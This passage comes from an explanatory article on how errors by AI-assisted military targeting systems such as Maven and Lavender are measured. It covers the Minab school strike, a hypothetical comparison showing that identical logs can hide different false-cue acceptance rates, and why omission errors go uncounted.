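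Minab is therefore not an established case of a cue causing an error. Calling it a commission error would require evidence that the software proposed the school as a target and that someone accepted it for that reason. The reporting suggests that the error may have come from outdated information instead. According to Semafor, satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones. Reviewers working from the same files without any software could have made the same mistake.

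The software may still have contributed by raising the pace. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people worked in parallel, so this average does not show how long anyone spent on the school. If haste was the problem, the remedy would be more time or more reviewers, not a more accurate detector. Besides marking images, Maven combines radar, satellite, drone and communications data and proposes which unit should strike, so "over-reliance on AI" could refer to several different decisions.

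### What operational records leave out

Armies publish some results from working systems, mostly about speed and staffing. In the West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that an American corps with Maven needed twenty people to match a targeting cell that had required more than two thousand during the Iraq war. This figure shows why armies want the software, but it does not measure how many false cues the twenty people accepted or how many uncued targets they overlooked.

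Even a complete log of cues and decisions would leave the first of these numbers uncertain. In a hypothetical example, two units each receive 1,000 cues and accept 700, and later checks show that 70 of the accepted objects were not targets. Their logs are identical, but the units may have behaved very differently.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Cues on real targets | 700 | 900 |
| False cues | 300 | 100 |
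| Real targets accepted | 630 | 630 |
| False cues accepted | 70 | 70 |
| **Share of false cues accepted** | **23%** | **70%** |
| Real targets rejected | 70 | 270 |

To tell the units apart, someone would have to go back and find out what the 300 rejected objects were. Armies have little reason to do this in wartime, and the vehicles will often have moved.

The 70 confirmed mistakes would also be hard to count in practice. A destroyed vehicle can be difficult to identify from the air. Investigators concentrate on strikes that attract attention, such as a missile hitting a school, so a mistaken strike on an empty truck in the desert may be recorded as a success.

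Missed targets are even harder to trace. If the software does not mark a launcher and the analyst does not see it, the log has no entry for it. The launcher may be discovered later when it fires, but by then it may be impossible to tell whether it was visible in the image the analyst searched. Collections of military accidents therefore contain many more accepted false targets than overlooked real ones, whichever error is more common. Breast screening programmes, by contrast, can at least count the cancers that appear in the years after screening.

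Operational records also lack an unaided baseline, because nobody judges the same images without cues at the same time. An earlier war fought without the software does not provide one, because the enemy, sensors, rules for opening fire and number of targets have also changed.

Outsiders may not know who made the decisive choice. Early press reports on Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases for suspected combatants, said that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. According to the West Point paper, those reports are probably wrong, and the way Israel used Lavender resulted from the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. A wrong strike would be an operator's commission error if the press reports were right, but if the paper is right, it could result from a threshold that commanders had set knowing that some targets would be false.

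An army could find some of the omission errors by having a second team search a random sample of the images in which the first team reported nothing. The second team would probably miss some of the same well-hidden launchers, so its count would still be too low.
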